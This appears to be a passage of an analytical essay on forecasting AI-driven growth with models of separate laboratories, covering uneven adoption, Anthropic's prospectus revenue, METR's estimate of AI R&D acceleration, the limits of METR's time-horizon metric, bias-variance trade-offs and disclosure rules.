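An adoption survey gives the same weight to a firm about to take over its market as to one about to close, so slow average adoption might be a poor guide to future economic growth. Suppose firms that rely on AI produce 1% of output and grow by 50% a year, while all others grow by 2%. The economy grows by 2.5% in the first year, 5% in the sixth and 17% in the eleventh, even if no other firm adopts AI.

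Whether this could happen depends on which industries those firms are in. Baqaee and Farhi point out that firms in the same industry mostly make products that can replace one another, while different industries mostly make products that people need together. Suppose that firms producing a tenth of output become ten times as productive, and that θ is 5 between firms in the same industry and 0.5 between industries.

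| Which firms become ten times as productive | Total output |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the firms in every industry | 5.6 times as high |
| All the firms in industries that make up a tenth of the economy | 15% higher |
| Either case, using Hulten's rule | 26% higher |

Average adoption is 10% in both rows. In the first, customers switch to the better firms, which end up with 99.9% of sales. In the second, the rest of the economy holds everyone back.

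The S&P 500 figures look more like the second row, since about half of technology companies have deeply integrated AI and hardly any companies in other sectors have. This is a reason to doubt that the current leaders will soon speed up growth across the whole economy. The pattern could change quickly if AI-heavy firms appeared in insurance, freight or accounting.

The first row also requires the best firms to take on about ten times as many workers and expand their output about 100-fold. A software company might manage that, but a builder or a hospital would need land, equipment, permits and trained staff. If Imas and colleagues are right about coordination, many firms would become unwieldy long before they reached that size. Rivals might also copy the best firms before they grew that much, in which case output would still rise but the adoption surveys would show it. For the surprise that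 sceptics of slow adoption have in mind, firms in many industries would have to grow very fast at the same time and be hard to imitate.

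## Are the data good enough for a model of separate actors?

A survey that counts every firm equally can miss the few that matter most, so a model of separate laboratories or countries needs data on each one. This table lists the published data on laboratories, roughly from best to worst.

| What the model needs | Main public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Epoch AI's outside estimates for five laboratories | Size of individual training runs |
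| Spending and revenue | Company accounts, including Anthropic's since October 2026 | Separate accounts for laboratories inside larger companies |
| Research productivity | OpenAI's internal figures and METR's study of Anthropic | One measure applied to every laboratory |
| Spread of ideas | Gaps between laboratories' benchmark scores | How much of a follower's progress comes from copying |
| Responses to rivals | Announced pauses, releases and contracts | What each company would otherwise have done |

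The data on countries have similar gaps. Epoch AI's figures show which country's companies own the chips, but not who uses them. The IMF's preparedness index scores conditions that should help adoption without measuring how fast it happens.

### Compute and money

Developers of closed models rarely publish the compute behind a training run, so outsiders have to multiply several uncertain numbers:

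compute in a run = chips owned or rented × share used for the run × speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × length of the run

Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run used 5% to 30% of those chips for 60 to 120 days at 40% of that speed, it would take between 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, that twelvefold range equals 20 months of growth.

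Revenue data have improved more. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the half-year figures, so the audited accounts don't cover most of the growth.

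The filing can also be used to check earlier estimates. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Epoch AI had reported that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during that quarter. Smooth growth between those figures would have produced about $4.4 billion in revenue, so the estimates were close. But at the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about twice what it had earned that year, so a modeller who used one measure for Anthropic and the other for a rival would badly misjudge their relative size.

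Adding up revenue across companies can also count the same money twice. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and these companies may also record those sales as their own.

Future spending is harder to estimate. Kahawatungu adds up Anthropic's named compute contracts to roughly $637 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither total shows when the chips will arrive. For example, Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Spread evenly from 2027, that would be about $16 billion a year. If spending doubled every year instead, it would be only $0.9 billion in 2027.

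The accounts of Alphabet and Meta are audited too, but they combine the companies' AI laboratories with far larger businesses.

### Measuring research automation from inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an independent measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount.

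METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

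The guess about AI's contribution matters most for a model of separate laboratories, and it is the hardest part to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A follower that gets better at copying can speed up even if AI adds nothing to its own research. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

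Staff reports of productivity are not enough to establish how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if slow experiments still limit progress. But a modeller who assumed that research was 12 times as fast would get a very different forecast from one who assumed it was twice as fast.

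Public data would also lead to a different conclusion than the company's own data. METR's estimate includes several unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even people with access to the private data can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little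 catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI publishes more detail, although it is measuring its own agents. *Research acceleration* reports that the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the share of serving code rose to 80%, the same agents would succeed 36% of the time. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the tasks they assign, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT.

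The same report estimates progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate on its original index is 14 points a year since late 2024, and Anthropic has a third version of the index. Differences between these figures could reflect the laboratories, the periods or the tests, so a modeller can't simply use each company's figure as that company's rate of progress.

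### The limits of METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is supposed to provide a common scale. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR gives each model many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A steeper slope means success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When a model can do nearly everything in the test, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve should fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

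In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which extends it at the long end. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours.

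Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to test on people. Version 1.1 of the test, which METR (2026) released in January, contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019, it stayed at 196 days.

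These differences matter for a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, and reaching a working month would require about five more doublings. These would take 2.7 years at the rate since 2019, 1.8 years at the rate since 2023 and 1.2 years at the rate since 2024.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic timing error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check couldn't test whether METR introduced a bias by using stronger people on harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) argues that equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress, which is a problem for the trend as well. Tasks of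 between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

There is also a dispute about what the tasks represent. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers were a small, biased sample and that scoring all the tasks automatically leaves little room for judgement. Naam estimates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says that extrapolating METR's scale gives figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

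METR extended the range of tasks in its test in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. This partly closes the gap for long tasks that a computer can score, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure". METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

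Missing observations are as serious a problem as noisy ones for a model of separate laboratories. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure models late or skip them. Version 1.1 started with only 11 models that had set a record when they came out. Split between three laboratories, those 11 models give an average of fewer than four points per laboratory, from which even a straight line requires estimating two parameters.

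### When a wrong model forecasts better

On METR's horizon data, a simpler statistical model that gave every AI model the same slope predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than one that estimated a separate slope for each. The AI models' true slopes probably differ, but the data were too noisy to show how.

Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, an error built into the model, and variance, the error from estimating its parameters with limited data:

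average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose five laboratories have true improvement rates of 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 points a year. A forecaster measures each rate from a short record, with a typical error of 6 points. The coarse model gives all five laboratories the average of the measured rates. This introduces bias, because the true rates typically differ from their average by 2.8 points, but averaging cuts the measurement error from 6 points to 2.7. The detailed model gives each laboratory its own measured rate, which removes the bias but leaves the measurement error at 6 points.

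| Model | Typical error with short records | Typical error with long records |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for everyone | 3.9 points | 3.0 points |
| A separate rate for each laboratory | 6.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Separate rates, pulled towards the average | 3.7 points | 1.8 points |

The detailed model is better when the measurement error is below about 3.2 points, and the long records in the last column reduce that error to 2 points. In the bottom row, the forecaster moves each measured rate most of the way to the average when the records are short, but only about 30% of the way when they are long.

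Noisy records are especially misleading about the leader. With the short records, the laboratory with the fastest measured progress would typically appear to gain about 23 points a year, but its true rate would average about 17. A forecaster who picked it as the future leader would be relying mostly on measurement error that happened to favor it.

### Models that agree about the past

More data of the same kind won't always help, because different assumptions about how laboratories interact can produce exactly the same history. Suppose a leader and a follower have both gained 15 points a year since measurement began, with the follower always 9 points behind. We couldn't tell from these data alone whether the follower would keep improving at the same rate if the leader stopped.

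| Why the follower kept pace | Follower's score two years later, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|
| It relied on its own research | 21 points ahead |
| Its own research added 9 points a year and it copied the rest | 11 points ahead |
| It matched the leader's effort, and halves its own when the leader stops | 6 points ahead |

All three models fit the record perfectly, so no statistical test on that record could choose between them. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs to observe an interruption, such as a long pause or a sudden change in secrecy. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was too short. Even if it had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the three models' predictions would have differed by less than 0.3 points at the end, which is too little to detect.

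Statements by companies help a little. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as indicating that the company will not slow down alone, beyond accepting outside evaluators. But a stated intention is weak evidence of what a company would do when a rival is about to overtake it.

### Designs in between

A modeller who can't estimate each rival laboratory separately can still use a model more detailed than a single world total. The simplest option is to multiply the total by the leader's share, as Dean did for *AI 2027*, which requires only one more data series. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of world compute at 10% to 15%. If world compute triples every year, that uncertainty moves the date at which the leader reaches a given level of compute by only about four and a half months. The correction removes most of the known error in forecasts of when somebody will first train a certain system.

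Grouping actors is the next step up. Latham-Proença uses two blocs of countries, and Cerutti and colleagues use eight regions. A model could also group laboratories, for example into leading closed, other closed and open-weight developers. Each group needs a growth rate, a lag behind the leader and a reason to expect the lag to last. Its members must also be similar, or the group average will hide differences between them, as the world average did.

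Scenarios such as *AI 2027* don't need estimated rules for how rivals respond, because the writer chooses each response. They can therefore include a merger or a government takeover that has no precedent in the data. But ten scenarios that end badly don't show that disaster is likely. Scenarios are more useful for testing a decision, such as by checking whether a limit on training runs works under all three explanations of the follower's behaviour.

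Agent-based simulation goes furthest in separating actors. The modeller gives each laboratory or government a rule, such as "release early if a rival is within three months", and simulates their reactions many times. The simulation can produce races and sudden collapses that the modeller did not program. But it needs a rule for every actor, and the data don't provide these rules. If each of five laboratories has three plausible rules, there are 243 combinations to run before varying any parameters.

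Existing aggregate models can supply some parts of a model of separate actors. *GATE* has an AI development module designed for separate use in other models, and leaves simulations of different market structures for later work. A modeller could run a copy of the module for each laboratory, although the research parameters would need new estimates. Keeping a simpler version alongside the detailed model also helps, as with METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the two versions disagree, the modeller can trace which added assumption is responsible.

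### What companies have to disclose

Securities law has so far done more than AI law to fill the gap in revenue data. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it must publish quarterly accounts and audited annual ones. These will give modellers regular data on revenue and costs, but not on the compute used in each training run.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute they used in training, but they only have to give these records to regulators on request, not publish them. They must also notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. GATE's developers estimate that the largest training run had reached about five times that level by the start of 2025, so a notification shows only that a model has passed a threshold well below the largest runs. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026,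 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to publish their training compute or the speed of their research.

Most data on research automation therefore still come from voluntary reporting. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It has also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same. These figures are comparable only if every company tests its models on the same text and adjusts for how each model divides that text into pieces. Without such a standard, modellers could use voluntary reports to track each laboratory's progress but not to compare laboratories with one another, much as the Census Bureau's two questions about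 AI produced two series that can't be joined.
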